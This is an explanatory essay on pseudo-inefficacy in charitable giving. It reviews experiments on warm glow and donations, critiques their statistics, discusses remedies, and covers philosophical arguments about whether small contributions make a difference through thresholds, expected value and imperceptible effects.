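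The six children lowered it reliably, with a d of about 0.47, and the shapes did not. But the evidence that the shapes had no effect is weaker than it looks. The researchers report a p-value of 0.92, which would mean almost no difference, but the t-value beside it, 0.91, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.37. With only 44 people in each of the two groups, the study could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also compared the six children and the shapes only with the child alone, and did not report a direct comparison between the six children and the shapes.

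Students who saw the six children or the shapes also rated how these made them feel, from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good). The average was −0.28 for the children, which is only slightly below neutral, and 0.31 for the shapes. Students who felt worse about the six children tended to expect less warm glow from helping the one in reach, with a correlation of 0.32. The correlation for the shapes was zero, which makes it less likely that the link for the children merely reflects a habit of rating everything high or low.

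A correlation does not show that the bad feelings caused the loss of warm glow. The last experiment provides better evidence, because the researchers created bad feelings in one group without showing them more children. Of 104 Göteborg students, 35 saw a child alone, 26 saw the child with six others out of reach, and 43 saw the child with six unpleasant pictures, such as one of a shark. The pictures came from a standard collection that psychologists use to arouse emotions.

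The unpleasant pictures and the six children made students feel about equally bad (averages of −0.53 and −0.54) and lowered warm glow by similar amounts (d of about 0.5 for both). The worse students felt about what they saw, the less warm glow they expected, with correlations of 0.35 for the pictures and 0.48 for the children.

This is the paper's best evidence that bad feelings can reduce warm glow. *Pseudoinefficacy in voluntary resource allocation*, Västfjäll's final report on a Swedish research grant, also concludes that emotions are a driving factor, after more than 30 experiments and field studies. But the shark result is a problem for the theory. If a shark lowers warm glow as much as six sick children do, awareness of people one cannot help may be only one of many things that reduce it. An upsetting news story beside a charity appeal should also lower warm glow.

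Both experiments were small, and the drops in warm glow were only narrowly statistically significant, with p-values between about 0.02 and 0.04. Results like these often overestimate the size of an effect, and some do not replicate, as happened in Mayorga's later test.

### Averaging good and bad feelings

Västfjäll and colleagues propose that the bad feeling about the six other children blends with the good feeling about helping Ofelo. Only the good feeling has anything to do with the gift, but people would not separate the two, and so would report expecting less warm glow from donating. This would then make them less willing to give, though these experiments hardly tested that last step.

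Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, place this explanation in a broader theory. They distinguish integral affect, a person's feeling about the thing under consideration, from incidental affect, which has some other source. A request to help a hungry child might arouse sympathy, while a sunny day puts the same donor in a good mood. People often mistake incidental affect for integral affect unless something reminds them of its source.

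The researchers suggest that people average these feelings instead of adding them. Suppose, for illustration, that helping a child feels like +8 and seeing another child out of reach feels like −2. Adding the two gives +6 and averaging them gives +3. Both are below +8, so a fall in warm glow is consistent with either rule. Telling the rules apart requires replacing the −2 with something mildly good, such as +2, which would raise the result to +10 if people add but lower it to +5 if they average.

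Other researchers have found that people sometimes average in this way. In one consumer study, people rated an excellent bed higher on its own than with a moderately good chest. Rhesus monkeys also preferred a favourite food alone to the same food with one they liked less.

The main illustration is the dinnerware experiment. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, asked 104 students to imagine a clearance sale and state the most they would pay for a set. One set had 24 intact pieces: eight dinner plates, eight bowls and eight dessert plates. The other contained the same 24, plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken. It therefore had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set, along with nine broken ones. (Västfjäll and colleagues give different numbers, which do not add up to the set's 40 pieces.)

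| What students saw | Price for the 24-piece set | Price for the 40-piece set |
|---|---|---|
| One set only | $32.69 | $23.25 |
| Both sets together | $29.70 | $32.03 |

Among students who saw only one set, adding 16 pieces lowered the price by more than $9. Västfjäll and colleagues liken the broken pieces to the six sick children. The dinnerware result seems solid. A replication project with 403 participants found it again (effect size d = 0.76, compared with 0.97 in the original), according to SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk abstract.

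Hsee, however, attributed the result to what people can judge easily, not to averaged feelings. As with the airport-safety percentages, people can tell that a set with broken pieces is incomplete without comparing it to another. In another of the 1998 experiments, people who each saw only one serving of ice cream offered $2.26 for seven ounces that overfilled a small cup and $1.66 for eight ounces that left a large cup partly empty. The larger serving had nothing broken or unpleasant in it, but it looked small for its cup.

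A similar explanation might work for Ofelo. It is hard to say how good helping one child should feel, but the six others make it obvious that most of the children in the picture will get no help. This explanation cannot account for the shark, which gives no information about the share of children in reach. It also fits poorly with the within-subjects results. Students who saw both sets of dinnerware recognised that the larger one was worth more, but people who saw every version of the request still reported less warm glow when other children were out of reach.

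The children experiments themselves give mixed evidence about averaging. If people simply added their feelings, six children out of reach should lower warm glow six times as much as one. In the within-subjects ratings, one child lowered it by 4.0 points and six lowered it by only 8.2, not 24. Averaging does much better. With one child in reach and one out of reach, the rating was 49.6, which is halfway between 53.6 and 45.6, so the child out of reach counts as 45.6. Applying the same value to the other versions, a calculation that the researchers did not make, gives:

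one in reach, six out of reach: (53.6 + 6 × 45.6) / 7 ≈ 46.7 (actual rating 45.4)

two in reach, one out of reach: (2 × 53.7 + 45.6) / 3 = 51.0 (actual rating 51.4)

Averaging would also produce the order the Oregon students gave, with the child alone at the top, then six children in reach, then two, then one.

The calculation produces this close match only if each child out of reach counts as 45.6 on a scale where zero means no warm glow. That is only slightly less than the value for the child in reach, and hardly looks like a bad feeling. The results for the shapes also fit averaging poorly. Students rated the shapes as only mildly pleasant, so averaging them with the good feeling about the child should have weakened that feeling, as the chest weakened the appeal of the bed. There was no reliable sign that it did. People may have ignored the shapes because they were irrelevant to the request,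 but so was the shark. People may also add their feelings but become less sensitive as the number of sick children grows, which would be consistent with psychophysical numbing. Västfjäll and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always combine feelings by simple averaging or adding.

Their review also gives a reason to doubt the last step, that a weaker feeling leads to a smaller gift. In one experiment, they put people in a good or bad mood and then asked them to donate. Those in a good mood gave more when the recipient was an anonymous victim, but not when the recipient was a named person in a photograph. The researchers suggest that strong feelings about an identified person leave little room for unrelated ones. Ofelo is also named and pictured, so by the same reasoning a shark beside his photograph might reduce the warm glow people expect without changing how much they give him.

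## Whether people give less: later tests and remedies

A weaker warm glow matters in practice only if it leads people to help less. In the two unpublished experiments in the 2014 manuscript, Västfjäll and colleagues asked participants how much they would give as well as how they would feel.

### Discouraged or spurred on

The original prediction had not held for everyone in pilot tests. When the researchers requested a donation for one child and showed six others who could not be helped, some people expected to feel a very strong warm glow and offered large gifts. The researchers therefore tried to separate people who were discouraged by seeing the six children from those who were motivated by it.

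In the first experiment, 662 University of Oregon students saw one starving child they could help and six children they could not. They rated their warm glow from 0 to 100, imagined having $25 in their wallets and said how much of it they would give. They also responded to one statement that thinking about the children they could not help had made them feel demotivated from helping the other child, and another that seeing those children had made them feel bad and had motivated them to help in order to feel better.

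| Reaction to the six children | Students | Warm glow | Gift, out of $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotivated | 203 | 60.0 | $9.45 |
| Neither | 269 | 66.0 | $10.81 |
| Motivated | 190 | 72.2 | $14.24 |

The motivated students offered 50% more than the demotivated ones, a moderate difference (d of about 0.5). Since the two groups were similar in size, knowing about children they can't help might discourage some people and encourage about as many others, with little change in the average gift.

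The experiment cannot show whether the demotivated students offered less than they otherwise would have, because every student saw the six children and no group saw the child alone. They might have offered about $9 to any child. They also expected more warm glow (60.0) than the people who saw Ofelo alone in the published experiment (54.9). The samples differ too much for a reliable comparison, but it illustrates why the label "demotivated" means little without a baseline.

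The sorting is also a problem because it relied on students' own accounts of their reactions after they had seen the children. Anyone reluctant to give had a reason to blame the six, since that is a more flattering explanation than indifference. Agreeing with the statement about motivation is close to saying that one wants to help, so one would expect the people who agreed to offer more. The three groups also account for all 662 students, which leaves nobody who agreed with both statements, although a person could easily feel discouraged and still give to feel better.

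Västfjäll and colleagues had some independent support for the two questions. In an earlier study of students, Mayorga found that those who felt demotivated scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions, and had more trouble managing their feelings. Such people may well be more upset by children they cannot help, but they may also expect less warm glow and give less no matter which children they are shown.

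The second experiment compared two groups, but neither saw the child alone. All 353 participants, from across the United States, saw one child they could help beside the same six photographs. Some read that the six could not be helped, and the others read that other donors had already helped them. Participants named a gift of up to $50, and the researchers paid a random sample of these gifts to Save the Children, without using the participants' own money.

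The researchers found no reliable difference in average donations across all participants between when the six children were out of reach and when they were already safe. However, the difference depended on the kind of participant (interaction p = 0.04). When the six were out of reach, the demotivated group gave least, an average of $13.30, and the motivated group gave most. When other donors had helped the six, the demotivated group gave much more than that, and all three groups gave similar amounts.

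Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that good news about the other children removes the discouragement in people who are prone to it. But the result could also come from sorting people by whether they said the children they could not help discouraged them. That question makes little sense if those children have already received help. It may have picked out people reluctant to give when the other children were unhelped, but people who misread it or answered carelessly when those children were safe. The careless group's gifts would be about average, so the same interaction would appear even if the six children had discouraged nobody. Only 51 people across both versions counted as demotivated, so a few unusual answers could also have affected the result.

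The ratings of the photographs raise another doubt. On a scale from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good), participants felt slightly good about the six unhelped children, with an average rating of 0.34. Similar children averaged −0.28 and −0.54 in the published experiments. Bad feelings about the children out of reach may discourage donors, but the average participant here did not report such feelings.

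### An appeal for Yemen

Mayorga supplied the missing comparison in 2019, in a study of 605 Americans recruited online. They read about the war and famine in Yemen and watched a 20-second Save the Children video about an emaciated child called Baby Nusair. About half then saw a photograph of other children and read that countless more were at risk, and that some had fled violence and were "often not able to receive aid".

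Participants rated the warm glow they would expect from donating and decided in advance how much of a $100 prize they would give to the charity if they won it. Mayorga drew one winner and paid out the prize, less the promised gift. With 605 people in the draw, promising $50 cost each participant about eight cents on average.

If awareness of children beyond help discourages people, the extra information should have lowered the averages. They all rose slightly.

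| | Appeal alone (304 people) | Appeal and children out of reach (301 people) | Difference (rough 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm glow, 0 to 100 | 58.5 | 61.7 | +3.1 (−1.2 to 7.5) |
| Gift, out of $100 | $45.26 | $49.58 | +$4.32 (−$1.2 to $9.8) |
| How much the gift would help, 1 to 7 | 4.25 | 4.37 | +0.12 (−0.16 to 0.40) |
| Share who gave anything | 84.2% | 86.7% | +2.5 points (−3.1 to 8.1) |

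The intervals are new calculations from Mayorga's averages and standard deviations. For warm glow, the steps are:

standard error = √(28.16²/304 + 26.43²/301) ≈ 2.22

95% interval = 3.13 ± 1.96 × 2.22 ≈ −1.2 to 7.5

The results are therefore compatible with a fall in warm glow of about one point at most. On the same scale, first ratings for Ofelo had fallen by 7.8 points when six children could not be helped and by 4.1 when one could not. The gap between the earlier fall of 7.8 and the later rise of 3.1 is wider than chance alone would usually produce (z of about 2.3). Either a difference between the two requests matters, or chance inflated the earlier fall.

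The results are compatible with a fall in gifts of at most a little over 1% of the prize. By comparison, the Göteborg students who saw two children instead of one had given 6.3 kronor less out of 70, or 9% of their money.

The third row of the table may matter most for the theory. Mayorga asked people how much they thought their donation would help children like Baby Nusair, a kind of question Västfjäll and colleagues had mostly not asked. People who had just read about children who could not be helped gave estimates as high as everyone else's, so there was no sign of a false feeling of futility.

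Opposite reactions in two groups could still have cancelled out in the averages, so Mayorga tested whether the extra information affected people differently depending on how well they managed their emotions or how much they relied on feelings when making decisions. Neither trait made a reliable difference once Mayorga removed one extreme case.

The result should not be treated as a refutation, for several reasons. Two thirds of the participants did a short thinking task before answering, which Mayorga was testing as a remedy. Among the 202 people who did no task, the extra information barely changed warm glow (60.3 without it and 60.1 with it), and gifts were $45.41 without it and $46.76 with it. But with only about 100 people in each group, the interval for the change in warm glow runs from a fall of 7.8 points to a rise of 7.6. This part of the study, the closest to the original experiment,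 therefore cannot rule out a drop as large as the original one.

Mayorga suspects that the video was so sad that it overwhelmed any other influence. Participants rated the photograph of the other children as less negative than the video. If people average their feelings, adding a fairly sad photograph to a very sad video could slightly improve the overall impression.

The text of the appeal is perhaps a bigger problem. People who saw the appeal alone also read that more than 11 million children in Yemen urgently needed lifesaving help, so both groups knew how little of the need one gift could meet. The extra information mainly added that aid often fails to reach some of these children, which is vaguer than being told that six named children are beyond help. Mayorga's study is therefore less relevant to Ofelo's case than to ordinary appeals, which tend to combine a sad story with a very large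 number. In that setting, a further reminder that some children can't be reached did not visibly reduce giving.

Mayorga's second study was about giving blood, and a sad video cannot explain its result. The 384 participants had never given blood or had done so only occasionally. They all read about a child who depends on regular transfusions and saw a cheerful picture of her. About half also saw a photograph of someone giving blood and read that 4.5 million Americans need a transfusion each year and that someone needs blood every two seconds.

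The additions did not reliably change warm glow, which averaged 67.4 without them and 65.1 with them, or people's intention to give blood. However, the study did not tell participants about any patients who could not be helped. It tests only whether a large need discourages people, as the slow form of pseudo-inefficacy predicts, and it does so imperfectly because it included an unpleasant photograph of the procedure.

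The Yemen study also suggests that a loss of warm glow would have only a modest effect on what charities receive. Warm glow and gifts had a correlation of 0.30, so differences in one account for about 9% of the variation in the other. This corresponds to about 37 cents more in gifts for each extra point of warm glow. Even if warm glow caused all of this difference, the original drop of 7.8 points, if real, would reduce the average gift by about $3, from $47 to $44.

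### Seeing more need

Other research suggests that seeing more people in need can make donors more generous. *Merely increasing bids increases charitable donation* (Weisz and Cikara, 2025) compared requests with a single bid for aid to requests with several. In six experiments with 6,153 people, several bids raised the amounts people intended to give and the amounts they gave. The proportion of people who gave something did not fall.

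The researchers then found the same effect in a natural experiment with 10,000 donors giving their own money. Several bids raised the average donation by $8.77, or 19.7%, which implies an increase from about $44.50 to about $53. Weisz and Cikara also ruled out some simple explanations, such as donors wanting to be fair to every recipient or anchoring on a particular figure.

These donors could respond to every bid they saw, whereas a donor to Ofelo could do nothing for the six. The two findings can both be true, since people may welcome further needs as chances to help and be discouraged only by needs they can do nothing about. A larger total can also mean less for each recipient. But the result counts against the broader idea that awareness of more need is enough to reduce people's willingness to give.

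Comparison may be part of the reason. Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic (2019), in *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit*, showed people two appeals together or one at a time. Seeing both made helping the cause they ranked as more important seem more beneficial and less costly, whatever it actually cost. A second cause can thus make a gift to the more important one look better, whereas comparing a gift with the whole problem makes it look worse.

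Bad feelings do not necessarily make people less generous either. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) reports an experiment in which 1,177 Americans read about and saw photographs of either one child or eight children from Darfur in Sudan. Those shown eight children ended up in a worse mood but felt more compassion. Slightly more of them said they would donate from an imaginary $25, though the difference was not reliable. As in the multiple-bid studies, all the children were possible recipients, so the experiment did not test what happens when some are out of reach.

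The experiment repeated one from 2011 by Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne, who had a different explanation for why people sometimes care less about larger groups. They thought people hold back their feelings when they expect helping to be expensive. In their study of 120 people, only those who expected to be asked about donating felt less compassion for eight children than for one. The repeat, which was larger, found no such pattern. A weakness of such studies is that charity-style photographs may reveal the purpose to the roughly half of participants who are not supposed to expect a request for money.

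### Believing that a gift will work

The belief that a gift will work seems to matter, regardless of how unreachable children affect people's feelings. In the meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, which Mayorga used as a model for the Yemen study, larger numbers of victims lowered people's concern for them, warm glow and expected impact, each of which was linked to helping. The standardised coefficients ranged in size from 0.14 to 0.35, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in one measure went with a change of 0.14 to 0.35 standard deviations in the next.

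In the Yemen study, people who felt more sympathy for Baby Nusair also thought their donation would help more (a correlation of 0.38). Correlations like this do not show which came first. Thinking that a gift will be effective may make people care more, or people who already care may convince themselves that it will work.

Experiments that vary the apparent efficiency of a charity provide better evidence. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated four older studies with 1,403 Americans. People preferred charities that seemed to waste less (d = 0.70, 95% interval 0.41 to 0.99) and charities whose past costs were lower (d = 0.59), even though a new gift cannot change what a charity has already spent. Beliefs about effectiveness therefore influence donors even when those beliefs rest on the wrong information.

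This work has replicated better than much of the field. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) reports on a review by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam. About 60% of the replications they examined reached the same conclusion as the original study. Two of the findings that replicated are that people give more when overheads are low and when their money is more likely to take a fundraising campaign past its goal.

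The same review found that statistical errors like those in the papers on pseudo-inefficacy are common in research on giving. Of the papers on giving that Bekkers and colleagues could check automatically, 46% contained at least one error. In 13%, an error changed whether a result counted as significant, and 70% of these errors favoured the researchers' own hypothesis.

For pseudo-inefficacy to occur, awareness of people who cannot be reached must make helping feel futile, and that feeling must lead people to help less. Research on efficiency supports the second step, but the evidence for the first is weaker. In the Göteborg experiment with one or two children, the fall in perceived effectiveness narrowly missed statistical significance, and in the Yemen study there was no fall.

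### Remedies

Västfjäll and colleagues compare pseudo-inefficacy to a visual illusion, which can persist even after people know it is false. They mention an airport where a misleading pattern of runway lights caused pilots to land short. The solution was to change the pattern. Charities could likewise say less about the needs a gift will not meet. One charity had printed "3 million in need" above a photograph of a starving child, which the researchers think probably put many donors off.

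They also suggest reminding donors where their bad feelings come from. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore had found that people reported being less satisfied with their lives in bad weather, but not if something had just drawn their attention to the weather. A donor who realises that the sadness comes from the six other children might likewise stop letting it make the gift to Ofelo seem less worthwhile.

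In a 2020 follow-up study, Västfjäll and Slovic tested remedies of this sort. According to Västfjäll's final grant report, three of them reduced pseudo-inefficacy: making people aware that their emotions were irrelevant to the decision, asking them to consider its moral side, and helping them to reason analytically. The report gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell from it how much difference any of these remedies would make to a charity. Related experiments give reasons for caution about all three.

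Mayorga's guided introspection resembles the first remedy. Before deciding about Yemen, a third of the participants rated how much certain factors should influence their decision, from "not at all" to "extremely". Everyone in this group rated the war and famine and the needs of children like Baby Nusair, and those who had read about children beyond the reach of aid also rated that information. Mayorga expected the exercise to help people recognise that information as irrelevant. A second group thought about the decision for 30 seconds, and the last group went straight to the questions.

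| Task before deciding | Gift after the appeal alone | Gift after also reading about children out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the factors | $41.15 | $52.10 |
| Thinking for 30 seconds | $48.95 | $49.69 |
| No task | $45.41 | $46.76 |

Overall, introspection made no reliable difference to warm glow, the size of gifts or the share of people who gave. But within the introspection group, people who had read about the children out of reach gave reliably more than those who had not. The introspection group accounts for most of the overall rise in gifts in the Yemen study. The low figure of $41.15 seems to be a side effect of the exercise. People who rated only two factors tended to write that they felt slightly manipulated and were sceptical of the charity.

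The ratings undermine the idea behind the remedy. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave the children who could not receive aid an average of 3.87, slightly more than the war and famine (3.75) and not much less than the needs of the children at risk (4.17). Most people evidently thought that children beyond help *should* influence their decision, and those asked to think about these children gave the most. Donors may therefore disagree if they are told that their feelings about these children are irrelevant, and telling them so could remove a reason for giving.

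Moral arguments have a mixed record as well. Nautilus' *This philosophical argument convinced people to give more to charity* describes several failed attempts by philosophers to write arguments that would raise donations. Moving stories about children a charity had rescued increased donations compared with a passage from a school physics textbook, but arguments that giving is good or a duty did not. As the title suggests, a later argument succeeded. In the review that Lake describes, people with stronger prosocial values gave more, but reminding people of those values did not reliably increase their giving.

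Analytical reasoning carries a different risk, which is that people may give less. In the experiments with Rokia, solving arithmetic problems or reading a lesson about bias made people less generous to her without making them more generous to anyone else. Such reasoning could narrow the gap between what people give Ofelo with and without the six children by lowering the larger amount.

Introspection worked better in Mayorga's blood-donation study, though not as well as the headline result suggests. It raised self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to do something, from 3.36 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.05). Self-efficacy is different from perceived efficacy as the charity studies use the term. A person may feel capable of giving blood and still think that one more pint makes no difference.

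The gain also did not last. In a second survey, sent five days later, self-efficacy averaged 4.43 among participants who had introspected and 4.51 among those who had done no task. By then, 7 of the 102 people in the introspection group had given blood, arranged to do so or tried to, compared with 10 of the 110 who had done no task. Although these counts show no increase in donation, Mayorga reports an indirect one, based on a statistical model that links self-efficacy to intentions and intentions to behaviour.

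Some techniques that don't try to correct feelings look more promising. One of the findings that held up in Bekkers and colleagues' review is "unit asking", in which a charity first invites donors to think about helping one person, then asks how many they want to help. This may suit a large problem, because donors decide what one person's welfare is worth to them before the size of the need can make that person's welfare look small. The good news in the 2014 manuscript, that other donors had already helped the six children, might also work, but a charity can use it only when it is true.

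Any remedy will probably have only a modest effect. *What works to increase charitable donations?* (2022) combined 21 systematic reviews, which covered 1,339 studies and more than two million people. The average technique for raising donations had a correlation of only 0.08 with giving, equivalent to a d of about 0.16. Detecting an effect that small with 80% reliability would take about 600 people in each group. Mayorga's Yemen study had about 200 for each task, so it could have missed an average-sized effect of introspection.

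Even a large effect may fade quickly. In September 2015, newspapers published a photograph of Aylan Kurdi, a drowned Syrian child lying face down on a Turkish beach. Västfjäll reports that donations to one Swedish charity's fund for Syrian refugees rose from 70,000 kronor a day to 4 million the day after the picture appeared. Public interest dropped sharply within a month, and donations returned to their earlier level.

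People with pseudo-inefficacy underestimate what their help can do. A successful remedy should correct that mistake without persuading them to pay for help that really is useless, so larger gifts alone would not prove that a remedy had worked. A proper test would need two appeals, one in which a gift would do good and one in which it would achieve nothing. Mayorga used only the first kind, so even if introspection had raised gifts to Yemen, the result would not have shown whether people had become better judges of what their money could do or just easier to persuade.

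## When a small contribution counts

Whether a feeling of futility is accurate depends on what a contribution would change. Some contributions help someone directly, some achieve nothing until enough people have made them, and some only make a disaster slightly less likely.

### Separate benefits

If the man on the beach throws back 100 starfish, 100 survive, whether they are 10% of a thousand stranded or 0.01% of a million. In the version of the story that Västfjäll and colleagues retell, the narrator comes to accept this and spends the rest of the morning throwing starfish back. Likewise, in Singer's pond example, pulling out the nearby child saves one life, however many others are drowning out of reach.

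Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that individuals often have as little influence as they fear, but makes an exception for charity. A donation may save one person's life even if it cannot solve the world's problems.

The other people in danger should affect the rescuer's decision only if the rescuer could help them instead. Someone who has time to reach either one child nearby or three farther away should go to the three.

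Dividing a joint achievement by the number of people who took part is closely related to drop-in-the-bucket thinking. In *Reasons and Persons*, a work of moral philosophy, Parfit (1984) calls this the Share-of-the-Total View and tests it by imagining a hundred trapped miners. Four people standing on a platform are heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. A fifth person could join them, or could go elsewhere and save ten other people without help. On this view, joining seems better, because the fifth person's share would be 20 lives rather than ten. But the four can save all the miners without the fifth person, so if the fifth person joins them, the ten others die and no additional miners are saved.

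In another version, only four people are available and the lift needs all of them to save the 100 miners. One of the four could leave and save 50 people elsewhere, but then all 100 miners would die. Leaving looks better if each person is credited with an equal share of the miners saved, because that share is 25 lives.

Parfit's solution is to compare what would happen if the person joined with what would happen otherwise. This also accounts for replaceability. Parfit imagines a choice between saving one person's life and another person's arm. Someone else will certainly save the life, but nobody else can save the arm, so the right choice is to save the arm. AI companies rely on similar reasoning when they argue that a rival would build whatever they held back.

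### Thresholds

Three people on the miners' platform would achieve nothing. Many joint efforts have a threshold like this, so what one person adds depends on what others do.

Suppose that a project needs 51 contributors and will save 1,000 lives if it gets them. Apart from the person who is deciding, 100 others might contribute. That person is pivotal only if exactly 50 of the others do. If each of the others contributes with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of this is:

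chance of being pivotal = C(100, 50) × p^50 × (1 − p)^50

Here C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 100, which is about 10^29. Multiplying the result by 1,000 gives the expected number of lives saved, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is.

| Probability that each of the others contributes | Chance that one more person is pivotal | Expected lives saved by that person |
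|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0013% | 0.013 |
| 0.4 | 1.0% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 80 |
| 0.7 | 0.0013% | 0.013 |

Dividing 1,000 lives equally among 51 contributors would give each of them about 20. The expected effect of contributing is four times as large as that share when p is 0.5, and about 1/1,500 as large when p is 0.3. A person who felt that contributing was futile would be badly mistaken in the first case and nearly right in the second, although the act is the same.

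One more contribution is equally unlikely to matter at 0.3, where the project will almost certainly fail anyway, and at 0.7, where it will almost certainly succeed anyway. At 0.7, a potential contributor has no cause for despair and can use the money elsewhere.

A sense of futility can also be self-fulfilling. If people don't contribute because they expect others not to, p falls, and each of them is then right that one more contribution would hardly matter. Changing those expectations can therefore achieve far more than one more contribution. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 would increase the project's chance of success from about 1 in 110,000 to 46%, even without the extra person.

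In practice, people rarely know p. Someone with no idea how many others will contribute might treat every number from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The chance of being pivotal is then 1 in 101, so one contribution saves about ten lives in expectation, the same as dividing the 1,000 lives among all 101 people who could contribute. The expected effect of one contribution therefore equals the average effect when someone is completely ignorant of what others will do. Philosophers disagree about how often people are that ignorant.

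### Chickens and paper T-shirts

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) defends consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Consequentialists seem unable to criticise someone who buys a factory-farmed chicken, since one sale appears to change nothing on the farm. Kagan assumes that the chicken's suffering is greater than the shopper's pleasure in eating it, and then considers how a butcher might restock.

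The butcher does not notice single sales but orders another crate of 25 chickens for every 25 sold. If exactly 75 people buy a chicken that day, any one of them could have prevented the order of a whole crate by staying at home. If 67 do, none of them could have, because the butcher would order two crates either way. A shopper who has no idea what the day's total will be has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a group that is an exact multiple of 25:

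1/25 × 25 chickens = 1 chicken

The size of the crate makes no difference, because with a larger crate a purchase is less likely to have an effect but would affect more birds if it did. Kagan makes an exception for a shopper who somehow knew that there would be exactly 66 other sales, and therefore knew that buying a chicken was harmless.

Budolfson thinks real shoppers are usually closer to this exception than Kagan supposes. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour buys the leftovers for fuel. If Richard sold more than 18,000 one month, he would print 25,000 the next. By Kagan's method, a customer might claim a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, an expected effect of one shirt. But given Richard's sales record, there is almost no chance that one purchase will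 take sales past 18,000, so the expected effect is close to zero.

Meat suppliers waste less than Richard does, but Budolfson argues that they too have some slack at every stage. Supermarkets, for example, sell out-of-date meat for dog food. These buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. Ranchers also base herd size mainly on their land, their budget and the cost of feed, so a tiny change in the price of beef would hardly affect how many cattle they raise.

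Kagan and Budolfson accept the same formula but disagree about which probability to use in it. Budolfson is right that ignorance is a poor assumption when evidence is available, as the difference between 1 in 101 and 0.0013% shows. But the T-shirt business is unusual, because its sales never come near the level at which production changes. Farmers do raise fewer chickens when demand falls far enough, so sales in their industry must sometimes reach a threshold. Neither philosopher estimates how often a single purchase crosses one, which depends on how supply chains work.

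### Small changes in the risk of a catastrophe

When a contribution makes a catastrophe slightly less likely, the basic calculation is:

expected lives saved = reduction in probability × lives at stake

Suppose that something a person does lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people by one in a billion:

0.000000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8

The expected benefit is the same as that of rescuing eight people for certain, but it is a tiny share of the problem. If the risk was 1% before, it is 0.9999999% afterwards.

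Parfit makes a similar calculation about voting. In the 1980s, a voter in a large, closely contested state had about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a US presidential election, and the country had about two hundred million people. The expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was therefore twice the benefit that the average American would get from that candidate's victory. If the victory was worth $100 to the average person, a vote was worth $200 to the country. The calculation works only if the race is close, for the reason shown in the threshold table. Voters may also be uncertain which candidate is better, but they would face that problem even if they knew that the election depended on one vote.

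It may seem irrational to pay attention to such small chances. Parfit agrees that people can usually ignore them, but not when the stakes are very high or when they take the same chance many times. Suppose that nuclear engineers ignored any fault with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on a given day. With 100 reactors, each containing 1,000 parts that could fail in this way, they would run the risk a million times in ten days. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

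1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Parfit (1981) had already made the underlying point in a letter. He wrote that one can plausibly claim that a benefit too small to notice is no benefit, but one can't plausibly claim that a very small chance is no chance.

Other objections are harder to answer. Engineers can test parts and keep records of failures, but nobody has comparable data on how one person's efforts change the risk of human extinction. An estimate of one in a billion could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, in which case the expected benefit might be 0.008 lives or 8,000. It may even be unclear whether an action lowers the risk or raises it. If the same action also has a 0.9-in-a-billion chance of causing the catastrophe, the expected benefit falls from 8 lives to 0.8, and if that chance is 1.1 in a billion, the action does more harm than good on average.

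A deeper objection is that the formula lets large enough stakes outweigh almost anything. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quadrillion future people comes to 1,000 expected lives, so the formula ranks it above saving 900 people for certain. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. However doubtful the victim is, the stranger can promise a reward so large that, under the formula, handing over the wallet is the better choice.

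If people ignore probabilities below some cut-off, it makes more sense to apply the cut-off to the combined effect of many acts than to each act separately. Engineers who ignored small risks separately for each part would soon have an accident. If a million people each lower a risk by one in a billion, and their effects add up, together they lower it by one in a thousand, which is not a tiny chance. Adding up the effects also helps check exaggerated claims. If the total risk is 1%, no more than ten million people can each lower it by one in a billion.

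### Effects too small to notice

In some cases, no single contribution seems to cross a threshold. Parfit imagines a thousand wounded men suffering from thirst in a desert and a thousand people nearby who each have a pint of water. These people can pour their water into a cart that will carry it to the men, to be shared equally among them. Each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice, but if everyone contributes, each man gets a full pint.

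Nearly everyone thinks that these people should contribute, but it is hard to explain why. Parfit's own explanation is that pain can ease by an amount too small to notice, since people make small mistakes about their own experiences. For readers who found this implausible, he suggested instead that each person should join a group that together relieves the men's thirst. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew this second explanation and concluded that we never need to appeal to what groups do together.

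Kagan doubts that anyone can feel a change in pain without being able to notice it, and argues instead that such cases are impossible. A torture machine might have a thousand switches, each of which increases the current very slightly. With every switch off, the victim says he is not in pain. If no switch made a noticeable difference, he would have to give the same answer after every switch, including the thousandth. But by then he is in agony, so at least one switch must have changed how he felt. If the same is true of the water, the desert is another threshold case, and each pint has some chance of bringing relief that someone would notice.

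The philosopher Julia Nefsky does not accept that every case must have a threshold. Even if every case had one, the expected relief from one pint might be too small to outweigh the owner's wish to keep it. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, therefore rejects the assumption, left in place by the other explanations, that an act is useless unless things would have turned out differently without it. Many Americans who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton in 2016 thought that their votes would help elect her, and Nefsky doubts that they were imagining an election decided by one vote.

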